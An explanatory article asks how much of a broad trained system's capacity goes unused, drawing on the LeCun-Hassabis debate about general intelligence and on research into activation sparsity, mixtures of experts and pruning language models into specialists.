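# Generality and specialisation in trained systems: does broad capacity go unused?

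## What "general", "specialised" and "unused" mean

A trained system gets its abilities from data or experience, whereas an ordinary computer program gets them from rules that a programmer wrote. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are trained on enormous collections of text. Brains are trained systems in a looser sense, since evolution supplies much of their wiring before any learning starts. Both learn much more than any one job requires. A language model used to correct spreadsheet formulas could also write a sonnet in Portuguese, and the accountant who uses it can swim and recognise her aunt's voice.

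Breadth takes resources. The developers of a language model pay for computing power and electricity to train it, and whoever runs it pays again for each answer. A brain uses energy whatever its owner is doing. If most of a broad system contributes nothing to the job at hand, a smaller system that can do only that job may be more economical. It may not be if the narrow skill depends on the broad learning in ways that are hard to see from outside, or if working out beforehand which parts a job will need takes more resources than learning everything and ignoring the surplus. Deciding between these possibilities takes measurements, which are easy to misread because people use "general" in at least two senses and "unused" in at least three.

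### How a language model learns

A language model is an artificial neural network, a very large calculation made up of many small ones called artificial neurons. Each neuron takes in a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple fixed rule to the total (a common rule replaces negative totals with zero). It then passes the output to neurons in the next layer. The weights and a few other adjustable numbers are the network's parameters, and training adjusts them. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) describes an early network, the perceptron, which read holes in a punched card and predicted whether the next hole would be on the left or the right. Today's language models have billions of parameters, and the largest have a trillion or more.

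The units in an artificial network resemble living neurons only slightly. Living neurons are cells with their own DNA and internal machinery, and the human brain has 86 billion of them, according to Quanta Magazine. They communicate at junctions called synapses. The brain has trillions of these, according to Jain and Lichtman (2026), who work on mapping its connections. Synapses are only roughly equivalent to parameters, but comparisons between brains and machines usually pair them because both govern how strongly one unit affects another.

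A language model works on tokens, pieces of text about the size of a short word or a fragment of a long one. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. During training the developers already know the next token, so they can score the prediction. This score is called the loss, and lower is better. It is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right token, so a probability of 1/2 gives a loss of one bit and a probability of 1/8 gives a loss of three. An automatic procedure then adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have lowered the loss. For a large model, this process is repeated over trillions of tokens.

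Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, and it uses broad data such as web pages, books and code. The loss doesn't distinguish valuable knowledge from trivia. Learning French verb endings lowers it, and so does learning the birthplaces of obscure footballers, if the data mention them. The textbook chapter *Future of AI*, in Deep Learning with Python, describes the result as a collection of millions of small functions that the model memorised in training and retrieves when a task needs them. If that picture is right, the question of unused capacity is roughly how many of those functions are ever used.

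Pretraining produces a generalist model, which has broad training and which people use for many kinds of task. A specialist model does well in one domain, even if it does worse in others. Developers can make a specialist by training a model from scratch on the domain's data alone. They can also fine-tune a generalist, which means continuing its training on a smaller and narrower set of examples, or prune it by removing weights, neurons or whole layers, ideally those that matter least to the task. Another method is distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate the outputs of a larger one. Developers often train the smaller model on the probabilities that the larger one gives to every candidate token, which carry more information than the single right answer.

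A mixture of experts keeps a model's breadth while reducing the computation needed to run it. Some layers consist of many parallel blocks, called "experts", and a small component, called the router, sends each token through only a few of them. The other blocks do no computation for that token but still take up memory.

### A wide range, or every possible function

People in the industry mostly use "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean systems that are as smart as human beings at a wide array of tasks (Sullivan, 2025, *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided*). But "general" can also mean universal, that is, able to compute every possible function, where a function is any rule that assigns an output to each possible input. A system can handle a very wide range of tasks without being universal.

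In December 2025 two prominent researchers argued in public over whether human intelligence is general, and much of the argument depended on this difference. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that general intelligence does not exist. He said the term really refers to human-level intelligence, which is highly specialised, and that people's sense of themselves as general is "simply an illusion". Chess, he argued, requires searching a tree of possible moves, and people lack the memory to explore that tree level by level, so machines beat them easily. He also cited Moravec's paradox, the observation that computers long ago mastered work that people consider intellectual, such as calculus, while robots still cannot do what any cat can. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* includes his remarks and the reply.

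LeCun had made the case more precisely in an earlier interview, AI Podcast's *Yann LeCun*, using a thought experiment. He imagines cutting the roughly one million nerve fibres that run from one eye to an infant's brain, then inserting a device that reconnects them in a random but fixed order. All the information would still arrive, but LeCun says the child would never learn to see as well as other people do, because neurons in the visual cortex connect mainly to their neighbours and the scrambling would put neighbouring points in the world far apart in the brain. The wiring suits a world in which nearby things tend to be related. The thought experiment is persuasive as an account of the visual cortex.

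Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, answered on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He wrote that brains are "in fact extremely general". He granted that any practical, finite system has to specialise to some degree around the kind of data it learns from, but his claim was about the architecture, which in theory could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He described the human brain and AI foundation models (large models with broad training, including language models) as approximate Turing machines. A Turing machine is the mathematician Alan Turing's idealised computer, which has unlimited memory and can carry out any calculation that any other computer can. Hassabis was impressed that people had invented chess at all, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

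LeCun and Hassabis disagree less than their tone suggests, since both accept that a finite brain suits some problems better than others. LeCun won't call the brain general because it falls so far short of covering every possible function, while Hassabis does because unlimited resources would in principle remove the shortfall. Neither standard helps much in telling a broad system from a narrow one. No finite system meets LeCun's, while Hassabis's would include even a 1980s home computer, which is also an approximate Turing machine and could run any learning program ever written if it had unlimited time and memory.

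Range lies somewhere between these two standards, and the scrambled nerve is evidence for both sides. The visual cortex may be unable to cope with the scrambled signals, but an engineer with a recording of them could probably recover the original order by noting which fibres tend to be active together. People often get round the limits of one part of their nervous system by using other parts, and tools.

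### Counting the functions

Arithmetic alone is enough to show that the brain is not universal. The simplest kind of function takes some binary inputs (each 0 or 1) and returns yes or no. Two inputs have four possible combinations, so writing down a function of two inputs takes four bits, one for the answer to each combination. Each bit can be 0 or 1, so there are 2^4 = 16 such functions. With n inputs there are 2^n combinations, so an arbitrary function takes 2^n bits to write down, and there are 2^(2^n) different functions.

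(In the interview LeCun applies this to the million fibres of the optic nerve and gives the number of functions as 2^1,000,000. That is the number of input patterns. The number of functions is 2 raised to *that* power, which only helps his case.)

Some functions have descriptions much shorter than a table. For example, "yes if at least half of the inputs are 1" can replace a table of any length. But no scheme of abbreviation can shorten the description of every function. A system that stores B bits can be in at most 2^B different states, so if each state fixes one function, it can compute at most 2^B different functions. When B is smaller than 2^n, there are more yes-or-no functions of n binary inputs than states, so the system cannot compute some of them, however long it trains.

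Storing an arbitrary function of 50 inputs takes 2^50 bits, which is about 1.1 × 10^15 bits, or 140 terabytes. If a brain has 10^14 synapses and each stores 4.7 bits, an estimate based on measured synapse sizes, it can hold 4.7 × 10^14 bits, about 42% of what the function requires. Even a function of 49 inputs, which takes 5.6 × 10^14 bits, would not fit. A language model with a trillion 16-bit parameters would be too small for an arbitrary function of 44 inputs.

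The synapse figures could be badly wrong and universality would still be out of reach, because each additional input doubles the storage required. A thousand times more storage would allow only about ten more inputs. Even a black-and white image of seven by seven pixels takes 49 inputs, nearly all of the 50.

LeCun also co-wrote a position paper that discusses the exchange. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) doubt that the brain is even approximately a Turing machine. They argue that even if it is, it has finite memory, time and attention, and can represent only "an infinitesimal fraction" of possible functions. They are right about the fraction, since for 50 inputs the brain in the example could compute at most one function in every 2^(6.6 × 10^14).

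We can infer little about a system's range from that fraction, though. Almost all of the functions counted have no pattern and no description shorter than their full table of inputs and outputs. Nobody could state one in a lifetime or would want a machine to compute it. Two systems with equal storage can both be unable to compute almost all possible functions, even if one can do forty different jobs and the other can only play backgammon.

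Goldfeder and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that people feel general because they cannot perceive their own blind spots. In the AI Podcast interview, LeCun gives the example of a gas. People can describe its temperature and pressure, but they miss whatever structure there may be in the motion of its molecules. There may well be useful tasks that nobody has thought of for this reason, and people certainly do some useful tasks badly, such as echolocation, or chess by a computer's standard. This is a fair reason not to treat the human range as the full range of what is worth doing, but it does not make the human range narrow. When the question is about resources, the tasks that matter are the ones somebody wants done, which excludes the patternless functions.

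### The case for specialists

Goldfeder and colleagues' second argument, about limited resources, bears more directly on what to build. They start from the "No Free Lunch" theorem: averaged over all possible problems, no learning or search method does better than any other, so a method that does better on some problems must do worse on the rest. They restate this in terms of energy, arguing that a system that spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none for each, so a system that concentrates on a few tasks will outperform it on those.

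They also describe a practical difficulty called negative transfer, in which training on one task harms performance on another because the tasks need the same capacity or require conflicting changes to the parameters. Their example of success is AlphaFold, an AI system designed and trained specifically to predict the structure of proteins. They think it highly unlikely that an AI that both predicts protein structures and folds laundry would beat a specialist at either task.

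The argument is weakest where it moves from infinitely many tasks to the few thousand that people care about. The theorem averages over the same patternless functions that make up most of the count for 50 inputs. Real tasks overlap. Love letters and contracts both use grammar, so effort spent on one can also help with the other. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several tasks together can improve performance where the tasks share an underlying structure, so the dispute is about how much real tasks share, which no theorem settles. AlphaFold is good evidence that a narrow focus can work, but on its own it cannot show that a broad system of equal cost would have done worse.

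They also argue that models that route each query to a subset of their parameters, such as mixtures of experts, support their side, because such models perform best when their parts specialise. A critic might hesitate to count these models as evidence for specialists, because each model as a whole is still a generalist. Its developers pretrain it on broad data and keep every expert available for any query. If specialised parts within a broad system deliver most of the benefit, there is less reason to restrict the system in advance.

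It is also not clear that Goldfeder and colleagues want systems restricted in advance. They write of their own argument, "None of this implies that generality is 'bad'." The goal they propose, Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, is a system that can adapt to exceed people at any task people can do, and to useful tasks outside the human domain. They would measure success by how fast the system acquires new skills. They write that a system has to be able to learn generic knowledge to specialise in many directions, and they suggest self-supervised learning, in which a system learns from unlabelled data by exploiting the structure in it. Next-token prediction is one form of this, although they expect better results from other designs. Their programme therefore looks a good deal like broad learning followed by specialisation.

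They would not accept a large stock of skills as proof of generality. LeCun repeated the point in May 2026. The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity* reports his view that intelligence lies in solving new problems without prior training, and that accumulated knowledge does not count towards it. That leaves open whether the stock is worth the resources it takes, and answering that requires knowing how much of it is in use.

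### Three measures of use

Capacity is what a system can store or compute, and researchers count it in parameters, synapses, facts or skills. Use is harder to define because the amount depends on how it is measured. In a hypothetical model of 1,000 units, one token activates 50 units, a coding session activates 400, and a year of traffic from all users activates 950. An engineer can remove 750 of the units at once without harming the model's coding.

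| Measure | What it is | In the imaginary model |
|---|---|---|
| Active share | The fraction of a system's units doing work at one moment, such as for one token | 50 of 1,000, or 5% |
| Needed share | The fraction that nobody can remove without worse performance on a stated task | 250 of 1,000 for coding, or 25% |
| Exercised share | The fraction of what a system has learned that users call on at least once over a stated period | 400 of 1,000 in one coding session, or 40%; 950 of 1,000 in a year, or 95% |

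A journalist could correctly report that 95% of this model is idle, that 75% of it is dispensable, or that only 5% of it is unused, depending on what is being measured.

The session activates more units than a single token does because successive tokens activate different units. Coding activates 400 units over the session but needs only 250, so the model codes as well without at least 150 of the active units. A unit's activity is therefore poor evidence that the model needs it. Perhaps other units can take over, or perhaps the unit's contribution was too small to notice.

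The word "together" is needed because two units may do the same work. An engineer can then remove either one without harm, but not both. A test that removes one unit at a time will mark both as dispensable, so adding up the results overstates how many units can be removed. The share of units needed also depends on the task. Translation might need a different 250 units, and a long enough list of tasks might need nearly all 1,000.

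The active share affects how much computation a token takes, and the needed share limits how small a coding specialist could be if an engineer cut it out of the generalist. The exercised share is closest to the everyday idea of waste, because it concerns what the model learned but nobody ever asked for. But a unit that one user uses once a year counts the same as one that everyone uses every second, and a rarely used unit can still be valuable, as a fire extinguisher is.

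The imaginary model makes an important simplification by letting each unit stand for one learned thing. In a real network, a single fact can depend on many units and a single unit can contribute to many facts, so counting the units at work does not measure how much knowledge is in use. Researchers can measure the active and needed shares by examining the network or removing parts of it. To measure the exercised share, they need to count facts or skills and know what people ask for.

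## How much of a language model runs for each token

In the imaginary model of 1,000 units, one token activated only 50, or 5%. Researchers have found active shares almost that low in some real language models. They have mostly counted active units in feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, whereas attention layers bring in information from earlier tokens. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues, 2026) reports that feed-forward layers in larger models hold over two-thirds of the parameters and do over 80% of the arithmetic.

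### A feed-forward layer, step by step

A feed-forward layer receives a list of numbers, x, that represents the current token in its context. In the simplest version the layer does two calculations:

h = σ(W1x)

y = W2h

W1 and W2 are tables of weights. Each neuron's weights form one row of W1, so W1x is the list of the neurons' totals. The activation function, σ, is the fixed rule that turns each total into an output, and h is the list of all the outputs. Each neuron also has one column in W2. The layer multiplies every column by its neuron's output and adds the columns together:

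y = h1c1 + h2c2 + … + hNcN

Here c1 is the first neuron's column, and N is the number of neurons. If three neurons have outputs of 2, 0 and 1, then y = 2c1 + c3, whatever numbers c2 contains. A computer can get exactly the same answer without reading the second neuron's column from memory.

Researchers often think of this layer as a memory. A neuron's row tests whether the input matches some pattern, and its column holds what to add to the output if it does. On this view, most neurons should be inactive most of the time, because each token matches few of the patterns.

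The computer has to process a neuron's row to determine that the output is zero, so it can skip only the column, which is half of a silent neuron's weights. Many recent models use a gated layer, in which each neuron has two rows. The neuron applies the activation function to the total from one row, called the gate, and multiplies the result by the total from the other. If the gate's result is zero, the computer can skip the second row and the column, which together hold two-thirds of the neuron's weights.

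### Exact zeros

The number of neurons that output zero depends heavily on the activation function. ReLU, a common one, replaces negative totals with zero. A variant called ReLU² does the same and also squares the positive totals. Before training, when the weights are random, about half of the totals are negative, so about half of the neurons output zero with either function.

Many more become zero during training. In *BitSparse*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested a small ReLU² model with 162 million parameters every 300 training steps, using text kept out of the training data. The share of zeros rose quickly from about 50% to 82%, although the training objective did not reward them.

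They also measured Nemotron-H-8B, a pretrained model from Nvidia with about 8 billion parameters and the same activation function. They ran 256 passages of web text through it, each 4,096 tokens long, and counted exact zeros in the feed-forward layers. On average, 92.73% of the values were zero. This share varied little between passages, with a low of 91.76%, but more between layers, from 86.5% to 97.2% among those they list. The count may be slightly high because they made it after the squaring step, which can round a tiny positive number down to zero.

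About 93% of the feed-forward neurons in Nemotron-H are silent for a typical token, but skipping them avoids the use of only about a quarter of the model's parameters. Each of its 24 feed-forward layers has 21,504 neurons, of which about 1,560 are active. Together these layers hold 4.2 billion of the model's 8.1 billion parameters, and the rest are in other parts of its hybrid design. Half of the 4.2 billion are in W1, which the computer needs to find out which neurons are silent. It can then skip the silent neurons' columns in W2, which hold about 2 billion parameters. Some methods use a small additional network to predict which neurons will be silent, which could double the number of parameters skipped if the predictions were perfect.

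Researchers usually credit Li, You and colleagues (2023) with discovering sparse activity in transformers, the design behind most language models, in their paper *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*. Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, also credit *MoEfication*, a 2021 paper by Zhang and colleagues. Sparse activity was already well known in other kinds of ReLU network.

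### When nothing is exactly zero

Many current models use smoother activation functions, which rarely if ever give an exact zero. SiLU, for example, turns a total z into z/(1 + e^(−z)). A total of −1 becomes about −0.27, −5 becomes about −0.03 and −10 becomes about −0.0005.

Cetin and colleagues trained two gated models of 1.5 billion parameters, one with ReLU as its activation function and one with SiLU. In the ReLU model, an average of 911 of the 5,632 neurons in a layer, or 16%, were active for each token. In the SiLU model, all 5,632 were. Yet the two performed almost equally well on seven tests of reasoning and common sense, with the ReLU model averaging 46.4% and the SiLU model 47.1%. The SiLU model probably wasn't making six times as much use of its neurons, since most of the difference comes from counting a neuron as active even when its output is as close to zero as −0.0005.

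For models like these, then, the active share depends on how small an output must be to count as zero. Szatkowski and colleagues chose a threshold by its effect on performance. For each token, they kept the neurons with the largest absolute outputs until these made up a chosen fraction of the total absolute output, and set the rest to zero. If six neurons have outputs of 5, 3, 1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a 90% target keeps three neurons and an 80% target keeps two. The researchers looked for the highest share of zeros at which a model kept at least 99% of its original accuracy, averaged over nine tests.

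Among pretrained models, the share of zeros tolerated ranged from 44% for Llama-3.2-1B to 74% for Gemma3-27B. Larger models generally tolerated more, although the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 tolerated more than the 32-billion version (72% against 66%). The share also varied considerably between tests, with no clear pattern. Szatkowski and colleagues regard their figures as lower bounds, since a method tailored to each layer might find more neurons that can be set to zero.

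These percentages are not comparable with the 93% for Nemotron-H, where ignoring the zeros changes nothing. They are closer to measuring the share of neurons the model needs, because the method silences neurons that were contributing something and checks whether removing their output matters. But the method chooses which neurons to silence separately for each token. A neuron silenced for one token may have the largest output for the next, so the results don't show that the model would still work with 74% of its neurons deleted.

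### Training for silence

Developers can also deliberately reduce the share of neurons that are active. Cetin and colleagues used ReLU and added a penalty to the loss proportional to the average size of the neurons' outputs, so that training favoured smaller and fewer nonzero outputs. At the penalty strength they recommend, only 29 of the 5,632 neurons in a layer were active for an average token, about 0.5%. Average accuracy on the seven tests was 46.2%, compared with 46.4% without the penalty, and began to fall when the active share was reduced further.

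Individual tokens differ widely from this average. Fragments of web addresses and of contractions, such as "doesn", activated the fewest neurons, probably because what follows them is easy to predict. Words such as "Vermont" and "formaldehyde" activated the most, as did the first few tokens of a passage, where the model has little context. In individual layers, the highest number of neurons activated by a token was often more than ten times the average.

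With 99.5% of its neurons inactive, the model processed text only 19% faster and used 15% less energy per token, even with software that Cetin and colleagues wrote to speed it up. The gains were limited because the attention layers and all the gates still run for every token, and graphics processors handle full tables of numbers much more efficiently than scattered entries. A low share of active neurons therefore doesn't reliably mean that a broad model runs quickly or uses little energy.

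### Mixtures of experts

A mixture of experts is designed to use only a small share of its weights for each token. The router scores the experts in a layer and picks the few with the highest scores. It chooses before any expert runs, so the computer can skip all the weights of the others. These weights form large blocks, which the hardware can skip more efficiently than scattered neurons.

Developers describe these models with two numbers, total parameters and active parameters. Mistral (2026), a French developer, lists 1.05 trillion total parameters for Mistral Large 4, of which 52 billion, or 5.0%, are active for each token. Gerke, in *Large 4*, had reported about 49 billion active parameters when Mistral released a preview in October 2026. The previous model, Mistral Large 3, had 675 billion total parameters, of which 41 billion, or 6.1%, were active (Mistral, 2025). Between the two models,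 total parameters grew by 56% and active parameters by 27%, so capacity grew much faster than the work done per token.

Mistral Large 4 runs four of its 128 experts plus one shared expert for each token, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, which cites the developer's documentation. The much smaller Mistral Small 4 uses the same ratio. Four experts are 3.1% of the 128, but 5.0% of the model's parameters are active because some parts of the model run for every token. If the 128 experts are equal in size, the parts that always run have about 20 billion parameters, and the four chosen experts have the other 32 billion active parameters.

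An "active" parameter in these figures is one the computer uses, even if the result is too small to matter. Szatkowski and colleagues tested Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses eight of its 128 experts and about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token. They found that the neurons inside its experts tolerated about as much silencing as those in ordinary models. Silencing half of the neurons in the chosen experts would leave the model using about 3% of its expert neurons for each token.

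At 16 bits per parameter, Mistral Large 4 needs about 2.1 terabytes of memory, all of which must be available because the next token may go to any of the experts. A company that wanted the model for one domain might be able to delete some experts, but it couldn't tell how many from the number that go unused for a single token.

### Silent now, active later

Suppose that each neuron in a layer is active for 7% of tokens, roughly the rate in Nemotron-H, and that its activity is independent from one token to the next. The chance that a neuron is inactive for 100 tokens in a row is then 0.93^100, or about 0.07%, so only about 15 of the layer's 21,504 neurons would stay inactive through a 100-token paragraph. Similarly, if a router picked four of 128 experts at random for each token, about five experts would remain unused after 100 tokens and almost certainly none after 1,000.

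Real neurons are not independent, and an average of 7% could come from very different patterns of use. If the same 7% of neurons were active for every token, the other 93% would never be active. Alternatively, there might be ten equally common kinds of text, with each neuron active for 70% of the tokens in one kind and none in the others. A user who wrote only one kind of text would then leave 90% of the neurons inactive, however long the conversation, while a varied group of users would soon activate them all.

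There is good evidence that activity clusters to some extent. Cetin and colleagues report that active neurons tend to be highly correlated within a passage, and they designed their software to take advantage of this. Kabakibo, Schniedermeyer and colleagues (2026), in *SelectInfer*, looked for clustering by task in Llama-3.2-3B. For each of three tasks (answering questions, summarising news and translating from German), they divided the prompts into ten groups of ten and identified the 40% of neurons most active in each group. Within a task, these sets of neurons overlapped by 59% to 70%.

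If overlap means the proportion of neurons that two groups share, chance would give 40%, so the most active neurons are clearly not random. But some neurons may be active for almost any text, which would raise the overlap within a task even without specialisation. Comparing the overlap between tasks should show whether the neurons are specialised, but Kabakibo and colleagues give two figures that are hard to reconcile, 68–72% and 24–26%. The first would suggest that the tasks mostly use the same neurons, and the second that they mostly use different ones. Their results are better evidence for a stable set of highly active neurons than for a separate set for each task.

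Neurons that are almost never active provide stronger evidence against independence. In the model that Cetin and colleagues trained with the recommended penalty, more than 30% of neurons were inactive throughout a training step, which covers just over a million tokens. Researchers call these dead neurons. An average neuron was active for about 0.5% of tokens, so if all neurons had the same rate, each would be active about 5,400 times per step. ReLU helps to keep dead neurons inactive, because while a neuron's total is negative, a slight change to its weights leaves its output at zero, which gives the training procedure no information about which way to adjust them.

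Even a million tokens can be too few to show that a neuron is useless. A neuron that is active once in every ten million tokens would appear dead in about 90% of million-token training steps, yet it would be active about 3,000 times over the full training run of 30 billion tokens. It might hold a rare fact that the model would lose without it.

Cetin and colleagues also tried to revive the dead neurons. After each training step they shrank the gate weights of neurons whose totals were always negative and added random noise. This almost eliminated dead neurons, but the loss barely changed, and average accuracy rose only from 46.2% to 46.6%, which could easily be chance. The dead neurons therefore seem to be surplus in this model. The penalty probably caused much of that surplus, since stronger penalties left more neurons dead. The 30% figure may therefore not apply to models trained without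 a penalty.

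## How much of a language model a single task needs

The dead neurons in Cetin and colleagues' model were easy to call surplus because they never fired. Neurons that do fire may also be unnecessary for a particular task. To find out, researchers prune the model and test what remains. The result for a real model is less definite than the 250 units the imaginary model needed, because it depends on how researchers choose what to remove, whether they retrain the model afterwards and what they test.

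### Scoring, cutting and retraining

Nobody can test every combination of parts, since even 1,000 units have 2^1000 subsets. Researchers usually score each part separately instead. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, score groups of parameters that stand or fall together, such as all the weights into and out of one neuron. If θ is the full list of the model's parameters and θ\*g is the same list with group g set to zero, the group's ablation score is

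s(g) = | average of [L(θ) − L(θ\*g)] |

Here L is the loss on one example, and the average is over many examples of the task. A score near zero means removing the group hardly changes the loss.

An exact score takes a separate test for every group, and Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, has 131,072 feed-forward neurons. For a model of this size, Michaud and colleagues estimate the score from the gradient, which gives the rate ∂L/∂θi at which the loss changes as each parameter θi changes. Setting a parameter to zero changes it by −θi, so the estimated effect is the rate times that distance, added up over the group:

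ŝ(g) = | Σ (∂L/∂θi) × (−θi) |

Suppose a group has two weights, 0.5 and −2, with gradients of 0.1 and 0.02. The estimated change in loss from setting both to zero is 0.1 × (−0.5) + 0.02 × 2 = −0.01, so the score is 0.01. The gradient only has to be calculated once to score every group in the model. However, the estimate assumes that the loss keeps changing at the same rate until each weight reaches zero, and −2 is far from zero. In Llama-3.2-1B, the correlation between the logarithms of the estimated and exact scores was 0.80 for neurons but only 0.05 for residual dimensions, which are the positions in the list of numbers that every layer reads from and adds to.

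The researchers then remove the lowest-scoring groups until the model is as small as they want. This usually damages the model, partly because scoring groups one at a time doesn't detect those that back each other up. A short period of further training on the task, called recovery training, lets the remaining weights adjust.

### Even digits

Michaud and colleagues first tried this on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. They started with a network that had two layers of 1,200 neurons and recognised all ten digits with 98.7% accuracy. The narrow task was to recognise only the even digits with at least 97% accuracy, using as few neurons and training images as possible.

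They compared four methods. One was to train a small network from scratch on even digits, and another was to distil the large network into a small one. The third was to prune the large network by its estimated scores and then retrain it. The fourth was to retrain the large network with a penalty, called group lasso, that gradually removes whole neurons:

R = Σ √(sum of the squares of a neuron's weights), added up over all neurons

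The square root keeps the pressure on a neuron's weights constant as they shrink, so some neurons end up with weights of exactly zero. Without it, the pressure would fade as the weights became small.

Both kinds of pruning reached a given size with fewer images than distillation or training from scratch. Pruning could also reach 97% with fewer than 25 neurons, about 1% of the original 2,400, which the other two methods could not do reliably. Cutting the network down quickly and repairing it afterwards often worked best. However, the original network was far too large for the task, so the tiny share of neurons needed is weak evidence about language models.

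### A smaller model for Python

The language-model experiment tested Llama-3.2-1B on a narrow task, predicting the next token in Python files from GitHub. Removing even a small share of the feed-forward neurons raised the loss quickly, but retraining on Python soon brought it down again. Michaud and colleagues removed 50% to 95% of the neurons and 50% to 90% of the residual dimensions, then compared the pruned models with small models trained from scratch and small models distilled from the larger Llama-3.1-8B. For a given number of parameters and amount of Python data, the pruned models had a substantially lower loss. The comparison doesn't count the compute used to pretrain Llama-3.2-1B, and leaving it out makes sense only for someone who already has the general model.

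They then tested whether the scores mattered. In one test they removed half of the neurons and 20% of the residual dimensions from two copies of the model, choosing them by score in one copy and at random in the other. The copy cut by score did better at first. After 5,365 steps of retraining, it matched the original model's loss of about 1.3 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), and the copy cut at random had reached 1.301 nats.

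If Llama-3.2-1B had one set of neurons for Python and another for everything else, random cuts should have done much more harm. Either there is no such division or the scores did not identify it, which is quite possible for the residual dimensions, given the correlation of 0.05. Retraining can also rebuild what the cut destroyed. The experiment shows that half of the neurons plus more training on Python can match the original model, which did not get that extra training and would probably have improved with it too.

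Michaud and colleagues call their comparison with the other methods tentative. They say that a more sophisticated way of choosing which parts to prune might keep some skills and remove others more cleanly, and that they did not tune the training settings for each model size. They also tested the pruned models only on Python, so the tests don't show what other abilities these models kept.

### Why skills rarely sit in separate parts

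A language model seems to have too few neurons to keep each skill in its own set, because it appears to track many more features of text than it has neurons. A feature might be the presence of a French word or an unclosed bracket. According to the superposition hypothesis, the model stores each feature as a pattern across many neurons, so each neuron helps represent many features.

For example, two units can store three features if their outputs can be negative as well as positive. The patterns could be A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87) and C = (−0.5, −0.87), three arrows at equal angles. To read a feature, a later layer multiplies each unit's output by the matching number in the feature's pattern and adds the results. When only B is present, the reading is 1 for B and −0.5 for the other two, and a ReLU turns the negative readings into zeros. When A and B are both present, the reading for each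 is only 0.5. This method therefore works best when features seldom occur together, as with most features of text.

Suppose an engineer wants to keep only B. Deleting the first unit lowers the reading for B from 1 to 0.75. Deleting the second makes the patterns for B and C identical, so the network can no longer tell them apart. To preserve B, the engineer has to keep both units, which also preserves A and C.

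When features are spread across thousands of units, removing a random half probably weakens most of them but completely erases few. Retraining can then strengthen the ones the task uses, which would explain why random cuts did so well on Python. Superposition may not be the only reason features are spread out. Michaud and colleagues note that a network's design may do nothing to align features with single units, even if there is room for them. In small networks they trained on artificial puzzles, the amount of overlap also depended heavily on the random starting weights.

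### Cutting for a chosen domain

Without retraining, the choice of what to remove matters much more. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning General Large Language Models into Customized Expert Models*, describe a method called Cus-Prun that needs no retraining. They run documents through the model and measure how much a layer's output h changes when they remove one neuron:

relevance of neuron N to document c = ‖h without N (c) − h(c)‖

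The double bars mean the length of the difference. For each document, the neurons with the lowest relevance count as irrelevant, up to a percentage the engineer sets. For a model that answers education questions in German, an engineer would collect German documents on all subjects, education documents in many languages, and examples of question answering from many fields. Cus-Prun removes only the neurons that are irrelevant to every document in all three collections.

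Zhao and colleagues removed 25% of Llama3-8B in this way. The average score on four tests from medicine, finance, social media and online shopping fell from 59.8 to 53.2. On the medical questions alone, the score fell from 51.8% to 42.9%. These questions have four options, so guessing would score 25%, and the model kept 17.9 of its 26.8 points above guessing, or 67%. Without subtracting the guessing score, the figure would be 83%.

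To make larger cuts, they also removed whole layers. They tested the result on three chosen tasks and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many academic and professional subjects.

| Share of Llama3-8B removed | Average on the chosen tasks | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.7 | 63.1 |
| 25% | 53.3 | 51.9 |
| 35% | 51.4 | 50.2 |
| 45% | 50.6 | 48.4 |

These are good results for pruning without retraining. A method that removes only whole layers scored 10.2 on the chosen tasks after a cut of similar size. Every cut lowered performance on the chosen tasks, however, so strictly speaking even the smallest left less of the model than those tasks need. General knowledge fell only a little further than performance on the chosen tasks. This suggests that most of the removed neurons mattered little to any task, and that the pruned model is closer to a smaller generalist than to a specialist.

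### Removing experts

Mixtures of experts seem a better place to look for separable skills, because the router already sends different tokens to different blocks. Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025), in *REAP the Experts*, score each expert by

S(j) = average of g(x) × ‖f(x)‖, over the tokens x that the router sends to expert j

where f(x) is the expert's output and g(x) is the weight the router gives it. Averaging over only those tokens protects an expert that rarely runs but makes a large difference when it does.

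Researchers used REAP, a pruning method, to remove half of the experts from Qwen3-Coder-480B, a coding model, without retraining it. The model's average score on two sets of coding tests fell only from 63.6% to 61.9%. When they removed the half that the router chose least often, the average fell to 1.0%. Removing the least-used half did less damage to the much smaller Qwen3-30B-A3B, whose average fell from 55.8% to 45.2%, but this was still far worse than REAP. How often an expert runs is therefore a poor guide to whether a model needs it.

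The share of a model that can be removed also depends on what the model has to do afterwards. When Lasby and colleagues removed half of the experts from Kimi-K2, a general model with a trillion parameters, its coding score stayed almost the same, falling from 63.1% to 62.4%. Its score on multiple-choice questions fell from 78.0% to 64.3%. On tasks that required using software tools over several turns, it fell from 35.5% to 16.4%, even though the data used to choose the experts had included tool use.

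Jha (2026), in *Half the Experts, All the Code*, tried to extract a coding specialist from a generalist, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. With half of the experts gone and no retraining, the model solved 89.6% of the problems in HumanEval+, a set of Python exercises, compared with 89.0% before. On MBPP+, a larger set, it fell from 77.2% to 72.8%. Perplexity on general chat rose from 5.2 to 12.0. (Perplexity is the loss expressed as a number of equally likely choices, so the model had become much less certain of the next token.)

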